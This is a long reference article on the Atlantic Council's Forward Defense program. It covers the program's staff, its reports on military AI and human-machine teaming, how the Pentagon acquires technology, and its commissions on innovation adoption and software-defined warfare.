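# Forward Defense, the Atlantic Council's program on military AI and defense technology

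## What Forward Defense is and how it works

Forward Defense is the US defense program of the Atlantic Council, a think tank in Washington, DC. It is part of the council's Scowcroft Center for Strategy and Security, and its staff and fellows study how the United States should prepare to deter or fight a war with a major power. Military AI is one of their subjects. The program has no official standing, so the Pentagon and Congress don't have to follow the recommendations it publishes.

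### Purpose and subjects

The Atlantic Council (2020) launched the program on June 2, 2020, to help the United States and its allies "contend with great power rivals". It announced four areas of work: foresight, which means identifying the long-term trends and technologies that will shape future wars; strategy for deterring and countering rival powers; operational concepts, or ideas about how forces would fight, along with the capabilities and military positions they would need; and the defense industry of the United States and its allies. The planned methods included scenario forecasting, wargames and fiction, and the launch event was titled "War Stories from the Future".

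By late 2026 the Atlantic Council had regrouped the program's work under three headings. "Industry and technology" covers the companies that supply the military, the obstacles to buying from them, and the adoption of new technology. "Future of warfare" covers strategy, force structure and readiness. "Strategic forces" covers nuclear deterrence, space security, homeland missile defense and long-range strike.

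AI has no heading of its own. It fits best under the first, but it also appears elsewhere. The Atlantic Council's *Defense strategy & policy* page lists an August 2026 report on AI and autonomy near a brief calling for a larger US nuclear force now that New START, the treaty that capped it, has expired. Its *Emerging technologies & advanced capabilities* page covers AI alongside directed-energy weapons and hypersonic missiles. In late 2026, the program featured three projects on its home page: a commission on the defense industrial base, a report on nuclear strategy and a task force on shipbuilding.

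The program's description of itself has changed. In 2020 its aim was to maintain "favorable balances of power" together with allies. The Atlantic Council later promised "an enduring military advantage for the United States, its allies, and partners". It now says the program "builds US military power to deter war and secure the future", and mentions allies only in the more detailed description. All three versions are based on the premise that the United States should stay militarily strong against its rivals, so the program's work on AI probably deals mainly with how the Pentagon can adopt it well, and much less with whether it should.

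### Who runs it and who writes

Barry Pavel, then director of the Scowcroft Center, oversaw the new program with his deputy, Matthew Kroenig. Clementine Starling, now Starling-Daniels, joined as the program's deputy director and later became director. JAPCC's author biography *Clementine G. Starling* (2021) still listed her as deputy director in May 2021. Pavel left for the research organization RAND, according to a later biographical note, *Barry Pavel*. Starling-Daniels went to an advisory firm, Beacon Global Strategies, but remains a nonresident fellow. Beacon introduced her as the program's "founding director" and praised her ability to help clients "translate opportunity into acquisition wins".

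The Atlantic Council (2026) named Joseph Costa director on January 12, 2026. Costa had been deputy assistant secretary of defense for plans and posture, the principal civilian adviser to Pentagon leaders on war planning and where US forces are stationed overseas. Before that, he advised defense and technology executives at The Cohen Group, a consultancy. Kroenig now heads the Scowcroft Center as senior director.

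Forward Defense has a small staff and a larger group of fellows. *Clementine G. Starling-Daniels*, the Atlantic Council's current biography of the program's former director, lists ten staff and forty fellows on the team she led. An earlier Atlantic Council biography listed nine staff and the same number of fellows. Both counts describe her time as director, and Costa's team may differ.

Staff run the projects, edit the fellows' writing, do their own research and help raise money. A 2026 job notice, the Atlantic Council's *Assistant Director, Forward Defense*, combines these duties in one job with a salary of $61,000 to $70,000. The assistant director would build up the program's work on space security by writing grant proposals, reporting to donors, managing budgets and taking primary responsibility for the space publications. They would also help maintain relations with partners and donors,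 including some in the defense industry.

Nonresident fellows typically earn their living outside the program, and some hold posts in the industry it writes about. Charles Hooper, a retired lieutenant general, joined the board of a defense and cybersecurity company while he was a fellow, as the council announced in *Hooper appointed to Two Six Technologies board* (2021).

Visiting service members make up a third group. The Scowcroft Center military fellows program brings officers and other service members from the United States and allied countries to the Atlantic Council for twelve months to study foresight and strategy and contribute to public debate. Dan Minnocci, for instance, argued in January 2026 that Congress should give troops a legal right to repair their own equipment. Michael Hogan proposed in 2024 that the government pay extra on current orders in return for the option to buy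 more within a fixed period.

### What it produces, and how to recognize it

Forward Defense's longest publications are reports, which carry their authors' names. Issue briefs are shorter, and commentaries on the news are shorter still, often making a single argument about a current decision. The program also runs commissions of former officials and company executives who endorse a shared set of recommendations. Fellows and staff write for newspapers and give interviews, which the program lists on its pages.

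Forward Defense also holds events. The best known is the Commanders Series, a speakers' forum that the Atlantic Council runs with support from the defense company Saab. The series is older than Forward Defense, with speakers going back to 2008. In 2024 the guests included General CQ Brown, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and Admiral Lisa Franchetti, then head of the Navy. At one event, *General Aurelio Colagrande on preparing NATO for the challenges of tomorrow*, a Saab executive who also sits on the council's board gave the opening remarks, and a Wall Street Journal reporter moderated.

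Other parts of the council also work on AI, and their work is easy to mistake for Forward Defense's. The council's Transatlantic Security Initiative, in partnership with NATO's Office of the Chief Scientist, produced *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* (Kunertova, 2026), which examines how enemies might attack military AI and makes seven recommendations to NATO leaders. The council's Global China Hub has a grant from the Carnegie Corporation of New York for a US–China dialogue that touches on AI.

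The safest way to tell whether a publication comes from Forward Defense is to check whether it credits the program. The Scowcroft Center's name is not enough, because the Transatlantic Security Initiative has belonged to the same center. The author's name can also mislead. Owen Daniels, who wrote the August 2026 report on AI and autonomy, published a paper on US–China competition in AI with RAND that March, and Forward Defense lists it among his press appearances.

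### The independence policy

The Atlantic Council's *Intellectual Independence Policy* applies to every program. Under the policy, staff and fellows generate their own ideas, publications represent their authors' views, and the council takes no positions. Any recommendations are therefore those of the named authors and commissioners, not the council. Donors must agree that the council keeps "independent control of the content and conclusions" of any work they help fund. The council lists its funding sources in its annual reports.

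The Atlantic Council states the condition in a written acceptance letter for any gift of $250 or more, and it publishes the names of donors at that level. It generally refuses anonymous gifts, with exceptions for some individuals. It separately reviews money from foreign governments and bodies they control, and as part of that review it also requires donors to accept public disclosure.

These safeguards protect a publication's conclusions, but donors could still influence which subjects the program covers. They can choose what to pay for, and the gift policy includes a promise to respect "donor intent".

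### How the Pentagon gets a new technology

Much of the program's writing on AI is about how the Department of Defense (also called the Department of War since September 2025) buys things. The usual term is acquisition, which the nonpartisan Congressional Research Service applies to everything from design and testing to upkeep and disposal.

Suppose a small company has software that lets a drone navigate when an enemy jams its GPS signal. Before large numbers of troops can use the software, it normally has to pass through several stages.

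The process starts with a requirement, the formal statement of what a new system must do. From 2003 the main route for approving requirements was the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System, or JCIDS. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024), a military service first identified a gap in what the forces could do, then set out possible solutions and, for new equipment, specified the performance needed. A council of senior officers, chaired by the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, had to approve the documents. Urgent needs had a faster track. Everything else depended on consensus, and critics complained of the delay. Auditors found in 2021 that the Joint Staff could not measure how long documents took to get through.

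Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and his deputy ordered that system closed in a memo of August 20, 2025, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Hegseth Cuts JCIDS in Move to Speed Weapons Development*. Under the November version of the order, the Department of War's *Reforming the Joint Requirements Process to Accelerate Fielding of Warfighting Capabilities* (2025), each service decides its own requirements as far as the law allows. The council of senior officers now ranks the most important problems facing the forces as a whole.

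An approved requirement does not come with funding. The service must also fit the drone software into its long-term spending plan and its annual request to Congress, usually as its own budget line or as part of an existing one. The type of money matters because development and procurement have separate accounts. For fiscal 2026, the Pentagon requested $142.0 billion for research, development and testing and $153.3 billion for procurement, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The process behind these requests dates to 1961, and in 2024 a commission on budget reform called for replacing it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* on budgeting.

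Once it has funding, a program office can sign a contract. Since 2020 it has been able to choose among six acquisition pathways. The *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) describes them in a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress. One pathway is for software, and in March 2025 the defense secretary made it the preferred choice for the software in weapons. Another, the "middle tier", is for prototypes and quick fielding within five years. The system then has to pass tests, which include cybersecurity tests on every pathway. In the last step, fielding, units receive the product, and someone has to train them and keep it working. The major weapon programs in GAO's review now take more than 12 years on average to deliver a capability. Software should take much less time than a submarine, but if it has to run on one of those weapons,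 its delivery can depend on the weapon's schedule.

### What Congress decides

Each year, Congress passes the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), which sets defense policy and authorizes programs, and a separate appropriations act, which provides the money. The House Armed Services Committee approved its version of the fiscal 2027 NDAA in June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee* (2026). Both chambers must agree on a text before the bill can become law.

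The NDAA can also change how the Pentagon buys. The fiscal 2024 act required the Pentagon to modernize its requirements process, and the fiscal 2026 act included measures to favor commercial products and to support capability portfolios, which are groups of programs managed together.

Program executive officers have traditionally managed groups of related programs. The Department of War's *Acquisition Transformation Strategy* calls for new "portfolio acquisition executives" with authority to "move money" and adjust what a system does. The U.S. Air Force gave its acquisition executives the new title in July 2026. But to carry out the change in full, the Pentagon would have to merge budget lines and get approval from Congress, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Sets Guardrails for Pentagon Acquisition Reforms*. Otherwise, moving approved money between budget lines during the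 year, known as reprogramming, can require lawmakers' permission.

Congress can cause delay by failing to agree. The military spent all of fiscal 2025 under a continuing resolution, a stopgap that largely carries forward the previous year's funding. This was a first, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*.

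### Why a working prototype may never sell in quantity

An office with a small research budget might pay for a prototype of the drone software, and the prototype might work. But that office often has no money to buy thousands of copies, and the service that has procurement money may have planned its spending before the product existed. People in the field call this gap between prototype and purchase the "valley of death".

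The Belfer Center's *From Silicon Valley to the Battlefield* reports that only about 5 percent of companies get from the second phase of the government's small-business research awards, which typically pays for prototypes, to the third, which is follow-on work with other funding. The center attributes the low rate to a lack of transition funding and a poor fit with programs already in the budget.

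Even a first production order may not lead to long-term funding. Brian Katz's *From Innovation Ecosystem to Industrial Base* (2026), an essay for CNAS, another Washington think tank, describes a second valley between yearly purchases worth tens of millions of dollars and long-term funding of $100 million or more. The commanders who like a product rarely control the long-term budget, he argues, and a new product usually gets money only if an old one loses it. The old one has contractors and political supporters. Katz works for a venture-backed defense technology company, so he has an interest in his proposed remedy, which includes cutting older systems to pay for new ones. But his account of the budget does not depend on that interest, and it explains why a product that tests well may still not be ordered.

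A prototype can also stall because its technology is unfinished, in which case a bigger procurement budget would not help. GAO found that 18 of the 40 programs that entered the middle-tier pathway between 2018 and 2025 did so with immature technologies, and that programs it reviewed were ending without anything troops could use. These programs are among the Pentagon's most expensive, and the findings may have little bearing on a small company's software.

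The Pentagon's November 2025 order is aimed partly at the funding problem. Starting with the fiscal 2027 budget cycle, officials are to set aside part of the budget as a "Joint Acceleration Reserve" for work on the forces' highest-priority problems and for solutions validated through a new program of engineering analysis and experiments. The order does not set the reserve's size.

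## Studies of military AI by individual experts

Once a military buys AI, the software has to work in a war, and its users have to know when to rely on it. Forward Defense's fellows have written about both problems, mostly in reports that combine interviews with published evidence and end with advice to the Pentagon.

The Scowcroft Center began this line of work in December 2019, six months before it launched Forward Defense, by publishing *A Candle in the Dark* (Nurkin and Rodriguez 2019). The paper sets out a US national security strategy for AI and has a foreword by former defense secretary Ashton Carter. Tate Nurkin later co-wrote two of Forward Defense's studies of military AI.

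### Why AI fails outside the laboratory

Nurkin and Konaev (2022), in *Eye to eye in AI*, wanted to give policymakers and technologists a shared understanding of military AI. Over eight months they interviewed former officers and company executives and examined the Pentagon's work on command networks, targeting and information operations. They name seven people they consulted, two of whom worked for Accrete AI, the study's sponsor. The report came out six months before ChatGPT, and parts of it are now dated. For instance, it discusses large language models mainly as a source of disinformation.

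The report's account of AI's weaknesses has dated less. Nurkin and Konaev call AI systems brittle because they perform well in training and in stable simulations but can fail when the data change or the situation is new. An enemy can also make small changes to the data or the algorithm that may lead the system to a wrong conclusion. Users usually can't tell how the system reached an answer, which makes the answer hard to check.

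They cite a 2021 Pentagon targeting test, first reported by Defense One. When the software had to interpret data from different angles, it was right only about 25 percent of the time, yet it rated its own accuracy at 90 percent. People can manage low accuracy if they know about it, but an analyst who trusted this rating would not have known.

Even so, Nurkin and Konaev wanted the Pentagon to adopt AI faster. They blamed its divided bureaucracy, slow contracting and aversion to risk, and they made three recommendations:

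- **Put safety and trust first.** The Pentagon should write its guidelines on responsible AI into requests for bids and test systems in a wider range of conditions, partly by simulation. It should also protect systems against tampering and work with allies on common norms. Testing has to continue after delivery, because the software keeps changing.
- **Agree with industry on priorities.** In an IBM survey of 250 technology leaders at defense organizations, only about a third saw significant potential for AI in logistics, one of the Pentagon's top priorities. The authors wanted clearer messages to companies and better training for acquisition staff.
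- **Bring small AI firms and large contractors together.** Most military AI would go into existing aircraft, networks and other systems, which large contractors run. Small firms worried about losing their intellectual property, and the two sides often misunderstood each other. The authors wanted officials to make introductions and to speed up security approvals.

They also warned that rushing out vulnerable systems just to "one-up" China would be counterproductive. Their case for speed therefore depends on better testing, which takes time and money.

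### Human-machine teaming

The program's next study, *How modern militaries are leveraging AI* (2023), examined how people and AI could work together. Nurkin and Siegel drew on workshops and interviews they held from November 2022 to June 2023. The study was also issued as *Battlefield Applications for Human-Machine Teaming* (2023).

Nurkin and Siegel divide human-machine teaming into four elements: the people, the machines, the interactions between them, and interfaces such as screens. In Project Maven, a Pentagon image-analysis project, for example, software tags objects in surveillance images, an analyst decides which ones deserve attention, and a display connects the two. Nurkin and Siegel argue that most teaming involves software with no physical form, although many people picture it as a pilot directing drones.

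One of their three use cases is sense-making and targeting, in which software combines data from many sensors and suggests targets or weapons to a human. Another is monitoring large areas. Task Force 59, a Navy unit in the Middle East, experimented with small uncrewed boats, each of which could extend the range of the unit's surveillance network by 30 kilometers. AI learned normal patterns of activity and flagged anomalies for people to investigate.

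The remaining use case concerns dense air defenses, such as those China has built in the western Pacific. In this scenario, a crewed aircraft has to strike a target protected by radars and long-range missiles. Uncrewed aircraft fly ahead, some as decoys, some to jam radars and others to search for targets. Defenders who switch on their radars and fire reveal their positions and use up missiles, but if they hold back, the drones can keep searching. The crewed aircraft stays farther away and uses what the drones have found to choose its targets.

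The drones have to be cheap enough to lose. Nurkin and Siegel say reusable aircraft of this kind commonly cost $2 million to $20 million, while single-use drones cost less. Whether losing them is a good trade depends on what the defenders lose and how quickly each side can replace its losses. Nurkin and Siegel acknowledge that the Pentagon would need more capacity to replace drones, but they do not estimate how many drones would get through or how many crewed aircraft the tactic would save.

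They do consider that an enemy might target the human controllers farther back or treat shooting down a drone as low-risk, which leaves open how many losses the United States would tolerate before retaliating.

The basic idea has since reached flight tests. In *A Rulebook for Surprises*, Search (2026) draws on experience testing "collaborative combat aircraft", the US military's term for such drones.

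Nurkin and Siegel's main proposal is more frequent and realistic experiments, in which operators try to break the technology to learn where it fails and how far to trust it. Trusting it too much is dangerous. Marine Corps planners who experimented with language models found that an untrained user might act on something the model had made up. Needless interference by people who do not understand the technology is also dangerous.

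Bureaucracy can keep one service from learning from another. The Army wanted an electronic-warfare algorithm that the Navy had developed. The Navy laboratory took nine months to approve the transfer, and after eighteen months officials decided that the agreement between the two services was inadequate.

Such stories are good evidence that an obstacle exists, but they don't show how common it is. Interviews and use cases can show what practitioners think and which uses are plausible, but to measure error rates or military advantage, researchers would need to compare forces with and without AI in similar conditions. The choice of cases also favors AI, because Nurkin and Siegel selected them to reflect the value of teaming. Six of the 19 people they name as consulted were Forward Defense fellows.

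The study is partly advocacy. Nurkin and Siegel recommend a campaign to "shape the narrative" about military AI that would stress its advantages, the Pentagon's safety measures and the central role of humans.

### AI when communications fail

Drones sent ahead of a crewed aircraft would probably face heavy jamming, and a drone that needs a remote pilot is of little use without a signal. Daniels (2026), in *AI and autonomy in contested operations*, starts from this problem and argues that US forces should presume that most future operations will be contested, with poor connections or none. The enemy might jam signals, attack networks or disable satellites. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, also expects US formations to be "jammed across the spectrum, and tracked in real time", according to Harper (2026) in *Joint Chiefs chairman says U.S. forces must prepare to be ‘hunted’*.

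Daniels consulted practitioners and drew on simulation projects, the experience of two companies, and Pentagon programs for buying drones and defending against them. This account is based on the Atlantic Council's published summary, which outlines the argument.

The argument for autonomy is that drones can lose contact with their operators. An autonomous drone could then keep tracking its target, while one that depends on its operator couldn't finish its task. AI could also help troops work out what is happening from incomplete information.

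The same conditions make the software harder to rely on. Jamming can cut off its data and create situations its training didn't cover, and Nurkin and Konaev found AI to be brittle in such situations. An operator who has lost contact also can't correct its mistakes. More autonomy may therefore be most useful where people have the least chance to supervise it. Daniels treats acquiring the technology and building justified trust in it as related but separate challenges, and thinks authorities, testing and training have fallen behind.

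Daniels draws lessons on trust from John Deere, which makes self-driving tractors, and from Tesla. Companies like these release autonomous features, collect feedback from users and improve the next version. The summary does not discuss either company's record, but the conditions in which Deere's machines work suggest that the comparison has limits. According to DTN's *Deere Autonomy Still a Work in Progress* (2025), the technology suits large, continuous fields, and a person still has to drive the machine from one field to the next.

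Deere's tractors also don't face an enemy trying to deceive them. The company can introduce autonomy where it works best and leave the difficult parts to people, while an army may have to fight where its software works worst. The army would also get feedback more slowly, because a drone that has lost contact can't report what went wrong, and one that the enemy shoots down may never report it. The companies' experience is therefore more useful for organizing updates than for predicting how reliable a weapon will be in combat.

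Daniels makes four main proposals. The Pentagon should make clear who has authority over an AI system at each stage from development to use. It should speed up feedback between companies and the troops who use their products. It should test AI against battlefield conditions that its training didn't cover, including by red-teaming, in which testers play the enemy and try to make the system fail. Military schools should teach people to use AI with "earned confidence rather than reflexive doubt".

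The testing proposal is the most important of the four, because the others depend on knowing where a system fails. But testing can miss failures, because an enemy will look for conditions that the testers did not think of. The 2021 targeting test showed how misplaced confidence could arise, but training should teach people when to use the software as well as when to doubt and override it.

*Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler 2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper published in the same month, reached similar conclusions. It examines eight bottlenecks, using autonomous drones as a case study. Steckler also recommends red-teaming and better test environments, along with minimum requirements for making systems work together and meaningful human authority over force. Steckler argues that trust will determine how widely the military uses AI.

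### How civilian rules could affect military AI

The Pentagon buys much of its AI from companies that also sell to civilians, so regulation of civilian AI can also affect defense. Deborah Cheverton examined these effects in a June 2025 report for the program, *Second-order impacts of civil artificial intelligence regulation on defense*. Cheverton compared rules and voluntary codes in the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union, China and Singapore, along with initiatives by international bodies such as the United Nations.

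The broadest civilian laws exempt military uses. Cheverton argues that these exemptions offer incomplete protection because the same technology serves both markets. For example, a company that sells image-recognition software to factories and the military may drop the product if a new rule makes the factory version unprofitable, and the military would lose it too. Courts could also interpret civilian rules in ways that limit what the military may do, and compliance could make military systems more expensive or riskier to develop.

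Cheverton sorts the initiatives into those defense officials should support now, those they should help shape, and those they should watch. The advice is also meant for companies, industry groups and legislative staff. It is based more on possible effects than on observed ones, so it is more useful as a list of things to monitor than as evidence that regulation has already weakened the military.

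### The argument from competition with China

Nurkin and Konaev based much of their case for speed on China. They relied on a 2021 study by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which reviewed 343 Chinese military contracts and estimated that China's military spent more than $1.6 billion a year on AI. They wrote that the Chinese military's AI budget seemed to match the US military's.

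The review supports that comparison less than the dollar figure suggests. CSET described its estimate as a minimum, so actual spending could have been much higher. It also found that AI and autonomy accounted for only about 1.9 percent of the Chinese military's public contracts from April to November 2020.

Nurkin and Konaev insisted that time was short, but they rejected as fatalism Nicolas Chaillan's claim that China's victory over the United States was "already a done deal". Chaillan had resigned as the Air Force's first chief software officer in 2021.

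In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) examined more than 9,000 public requests for AI-related products and services that the Chinese military issued in 2023 and 2024. They focused on command, intelligence, cyber operations and targeting. Many requests were for small projects, often with deadlines of three to six months, which suggests rapid experimentation. Several sought ways to find US ships and submarines or to counter US satellites.

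The figures of 343 contracts and 9,000 requests cannot be compared to measure growth, because the two studies cover different periods and count different things, and a request may never lead to a working product. Probasco and colleagues had no data on how well the systems performed or whether units adopted them. They judge that China trails the United States in the most advanced AI models, but warn that a lead in models does not guarantee a lead in military use.

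China has acquisition problems of its own. Many of the requests require bidders to have operated for at least three years, which excludes some startups. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China’s Military-Civil Fusion* found that state-owned companies were still the leading suppliers of military AI, though newer vendors had a substantial role. The evidence is reason to take Chinese competition seriously, but it does not establish which military is ahead in using AI.

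Nurkin and Siegel cited China as the Pentagon's "pacing challenge", the rival against which it measured itself. According to *Constraint Breeds Lethality*, an Army War College publication, the 2026 National Defense Strategy has since put the US homeland and the Western Hemisphere first and deterring China second.

Daniels has also written about China outside the program. In the RAND paper *Open Models, Soft Power, and the Spectrum of U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition*, Daniels and Dohmen (2026) treat military power as only one part of the competition. They argue that China hopes to gain influence by spreading its technology abroad, including open models, which developers elsewhere can adapt. They recommend more support for American open models, incentives for permissive licenses and a "recalibration" of export controls. Probasco and colleagues warn that relaxing export controls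 on advanced chips would help China's armed forces develop AI.

### Human control and the war with Iran

One objection to the program's case for adopting AI faster is that the software's behavior may be hard to predict. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), compares new autonomous weapons with older automated air defenses. The older systems caused tragic accidents, but investigators could work out afterward why they had failed. Machine-learning systems are harder to predict outside the conditions they were trained in. ARI accepts a serious case for military autonomy, but it is especially concerned about proposals to extend autonomous targeting from air defense to cities and ground combat.

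ARI and the program's authors agree that AI is brittle. ARI stresses the risk of using autonomous targeting in less controlled settings, while the program's authors also stress the risk of falling behind. Better testing would help with both problems, but it can't cover every situation in a war.

The program favors keeping people in charge. Nurkin and Konaev describe AI as supporting intelligence staff while humans make the final targeting decisions. Nurkin and Siegel want human judgment at the center of every team, but they leave some difficult questions open, including when a machine's judgment might override a commander's. They also ask how the risk of AI errors compares with that of human errors, but their study lacks the error rates needed to answer this.

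A commander can't approve each strike by a drone that has lost communications, so human control would have to come earlier, through limits on where the drone may go, what it may attack and for how long. Daniels's call for clear authority at every stage suggests this approach, but the summary does not specify what limits would be enough.

Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, write that when the 2026 war with Iran began, US Central Command used Anthropic's Claude, through Palantir's Maven Smart System, to propose and rank targets. It produced about 1,000 in 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds. Many analysts could have worked at once, so the average doesn't show how long people spent on each target. Still, the pace shows why having a human make the final decision is an incomplete safeguard unless that person has time to check the evidence.

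The US military struck more than 13,000 targets in the war, according to Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026), which CNAS republished. Readers cannot tell from either total how many of AI's suggestions were wrong. Both accounts come from writers outside Forward Defense.

Other parts of the Atlantic Council have addressed related questions. In a study for the Transatlantic Security Initiative, Kunertova argues that using AI in an attack does not by itself make nuclear escalation more likely, but that AI's speed and opacity leave more room for human error. A separate commission produced the council's *US leadership in the age of AI* (2026) with help from the GeoTech Center.

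Commenting on the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, Forward Defense's Daniels told CNN in February that the company could lose business and customers' trust, according to the Atlantic Council's *Daniels quoted in CNN article on the Anthropic safety saga* (2026). The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, and in March a federal judge granted the company a preliminary injunction, according to LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*. The dispute raised questions about whether the military should use language models in lethal autonomous weapons, and who decides what a contract permitting "any lawful use" allows. Daniels proposes settling who has authority over military AI, which would require deciding how much authority the supplier keeps.

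## The commissions on Pentagon technology and software

Forward Defense's individual authors mostly write about how troops should use AI, while its commissions study how the Pentagon gets new technology in the first place. The program has launched three commissions since 2022, and Stephen Rodriguez, founder of a defense consulting firm, has directed all of them.

### How a commission works

A commission's report has its members' reputations behind it as well as its authors', while a signed study depends on its authors' alone. Prominent co-chairs lead each commission, and the other commissioners are mostly former officials, retired officers and investors. Company executives sit as "industry commissioners". At its first meeting, in January 2024, the software commission discussed the scope of its work and the main obstacles to adopting software, according to the Atlantic Council. A few authors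 then do the interviews and write the report, with help from Forward Defense staff. Whitney McNamara of Beacon Global Strategies and Peter Modigliani, an acquisition specialist, worked on both finished commissions.

Mark Esper, defense secretary in 2019 and 2020, co-chaired both commissions. The first ended with 14 regular commissioners, including the co-chairs, and another eight from industry. The second had 17 regular commissioners and 21 from industry, so company executives were in the majority.

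In their forewords, the co-chairs present the recommendations as the commission's own. But a disclaimer in the software report attributes the analysis and recommendations to "the authors alone" and adds that commissioners may not share them. Neither report has a section for votes or dissenting views. The members' names add credibility to each report as a whole, but they don't show that every member agreed with every proposal.

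### The adoption problem

The Commission on Defense Innovation Adoption started work in 2022. *Atlantic Council Commission on Defense Innovation Adoption interim report* (Lofgren, McNamara and Modigliani, 2023) made ten recommendations. The final report, *Atlantic Council Commission on Defense Innovation Adoption* (McNamara, Modigliani and colleagues, 2024), repeated them and added eight success stories. The commission interviewed more than sixty people in the Pentagon, industry and Congress.

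Esper and the other co-chair, former Air Force secretary Deborah Lee James, concluded that the United States has "an innovation adoption problem" rather than an innovation problem. American companies lead in AI and many other technologies, but the Pentagon struggles to find these technologies and put them to military use. Their report attributes this to a system designed when the Pentagon was the world's largest funder of research and development. By 2020, the federal share of US research spending had fallen below 20 percent, and companies were developing many of the most important technologies for other customers.

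This diagnosis is most useful for products that are ready to buy, and less useful where the technology is still immature, as GAO found it to be in many middle-tier programs.

The co-chairs named three areas for reform, and the ten recommendations fall roughly into them:

- To reform acquisition, five offices would try managing their programs as portfolios. Other organizations would copy the Space Development Agency, a part of the Space Force that fields existing technology quickly. The Pentagon would also rebuild JCIDS, and senior leaders would step in when a software requirement took more than six months or a hardware requirement more than twelve.
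- To lower the barriers for new companies, the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which connects the Pentagon with commercial technology firms, would report directly to the deputy secretary. More companies with venture capital owners could compete for small-business research awards. Congress would ease accounting rules, spend more on procurement and create a "bridge fund" for technologies that had done well in exercises.
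- To make budgets more flexible, Congress and the Pentagon would merge budget lines and relax the limits on reprogramming. Six-page program overviews and a searchable database would replace much of the current paperwork.

The procurement proposal is the largest in dollar terms. The authors calculate that from 1990 to 2019 the Pentagon put 39 percent of its investment money into research and 61 percent into procurement. Returning to that ratio would have added more than $20 billion to procurement. The Pentagon's fiscal 2026 request put about 48 percent into research and 52 percent into procurement.

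Most of the recommendations needed at least some action by Congress, as MeriTalk (2024) noted.

### Portfolios, budget lines and the bridge fund

The official in charge of drones may have a dozen programs, each with its own requirement and budget line, but no money in the line that could fund the company's software for helping drones navigate under jamming.

Under the commission's model, a short document would state what the whole portfolio had to achieve, and the Joint Staff would approve it within thirty days. The official could then shift money among products that served the same purpose. The Army, Navy, Air Force, Special Operations Command and one defense agency would each choose a portfolio for the trial. Each portfolio would receive at least $20 million a year for three years for staff and tools, a total of at least $300 million across all five.

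The model would not work if the money stayed in small, separate accounts. The Pentagon had more than 1,700 budget lines for research and procurement, and the commission wanted to remove at least 200 a year for three years, which would leave about 1,100. Its suggested candidates included software and lines under $20 million. Fewer, larger lines would give officials more room to respond to a new threat or product. They would also make it harder for Congress to see what it was paying for, so the commission wanted merged accounts in the trial portfolios to still show their major elements.

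Reprogramming is the other way to move the money. As the commission described the rules, a shift needed prior approval from Congress if it exceeded $10 million or 20 percent of the line, whichever was less. If officials wanted to take $8 million from a $30 million research line to pay for the drone software, they would have to wait for approval, because the limit would be $6 million, or 20 percent of that line.

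The commission offered two alternatives. One would keep the limit but replace prior approval with notification. Officials would tell Congress about the $8 million shift, and lawmakers would have thirty days to request a briefing or reject it. If they did nothing, the money could move. Prior approval would still be required in some cases, such as for items that Congress had specifically cut.

The other option would raise the limit to at least $40 million for research and $100 million for procurement, so the $8 million shift would need no prior approval. This assumes that the 20 percent test would disappear, as the wording implies. If the test stayed, the limit for this line would still be $6 million and the shift would still need approval. Without it, officials could move the entire $30 million without asking. The commission defends the higher figures as a return to older limits of $15 million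 and $40 million, adjusted for inflation, but small lines would no longer have any limit. Notification is better for Congress, since lawmakers could still stop a transfer they disliked.

The bridge fund would help with a different delay. Even when commanders agree that a technology did well in an exercise, the Pentagon often takes two to four years to write a requirement, find money and arrange a contract. The commission asked Congress for a $250 million pilot to buy technologies that would help deter China. The money would go directly to acquisition offices within 180 days of an exercise and would cover at most five products. In the report's hypothetical example, a company demonstrates small undersea drones at a Pacific exercise, wins a first production contract within sixty days and has its drones in service the following year.

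A fund like this could support a company from prototype to first order. It would help less with the second valley of death that Katz describes, because the product would still need a place in the long-term budget.

### Eight success stories

According to MeriTalk, James said at the launch of the final report that the stories showed "how success can be achieved even within the current system" and hoped such cases would stop being rare.

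One story is about the Army's search for a small drone for infantry platoons, after the Pentagon grounded Chinese-made models in 2019. More than thirty companies submitted proposals through DIU, and the Army tested five finalists before choosing a winner. McNamara and colleagues link the effort to the delivery of more than a thousand drones in less than three years. Another story is about Task Force 59, the Navy unit that experimented with uncrewed boats. It could not get money to buy drones, so it paid companies for the data instead.

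Three of the eight stories come from one Navy office, PEO Digital, which buys information technology. It reorganized its programs into eight portfolios, helped replace a 500-page requirements document with a ten-page one, and cut contract award times by eight months in some pilots. The remaining stories involve autonomous drones for Air Force special operations, software that combines threat data for US Northern Command, and a device that counts the rounds fired by the Army's new rifle.

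The stories are good evidence that determined officials can buy quickly under existing rules. They don't test the recommendations, because the authors chose successes and then matched each one to the proposals it seemed to support. A test would also need failures, such as an office that adopted portfolios and got no faster, or a company that received early production money and still went under. The Navy office's results might owe more to good managers, or to office software being easier to buy than a missile, than to portfolios. Northern Command's supplier invested its own money and accepted slower growth, which many small companies can't afford to do.

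The paper also matches its stories to its recommendations carelessly. It says the stories reflect all but one of the recommendations, but by its own labels, no story illustrates merging budget lines, modernizing budget documents or copying the Space Development Agency.

The commission also gave each recommendation a measure of success. Some would measure results, such as at least ten contracts worth more than $50 million for companies new to defense. Others would show only that someone had taken the commission's advice. The reprogramming recommendation, for example, counts as a success if Congress adopts the recommended language, even if troops don't get anything sooner.

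### Software-defined warfare

The Atlantic Council (2023) launched the second commission in December 2023, with Esper, former acting deputy defense secretary Christine Fox and Purdue University president Mung Chiang as co-chairs. McNamara, Modigliani and Nurkin (2025), in *Commission on Software-Defined Warfare*, define software-defined warfare as the continuous delivery of new technology and interoperable software into existing and future military systems. They call the result a "software-centric, hardware-enabled approach to warfighting".

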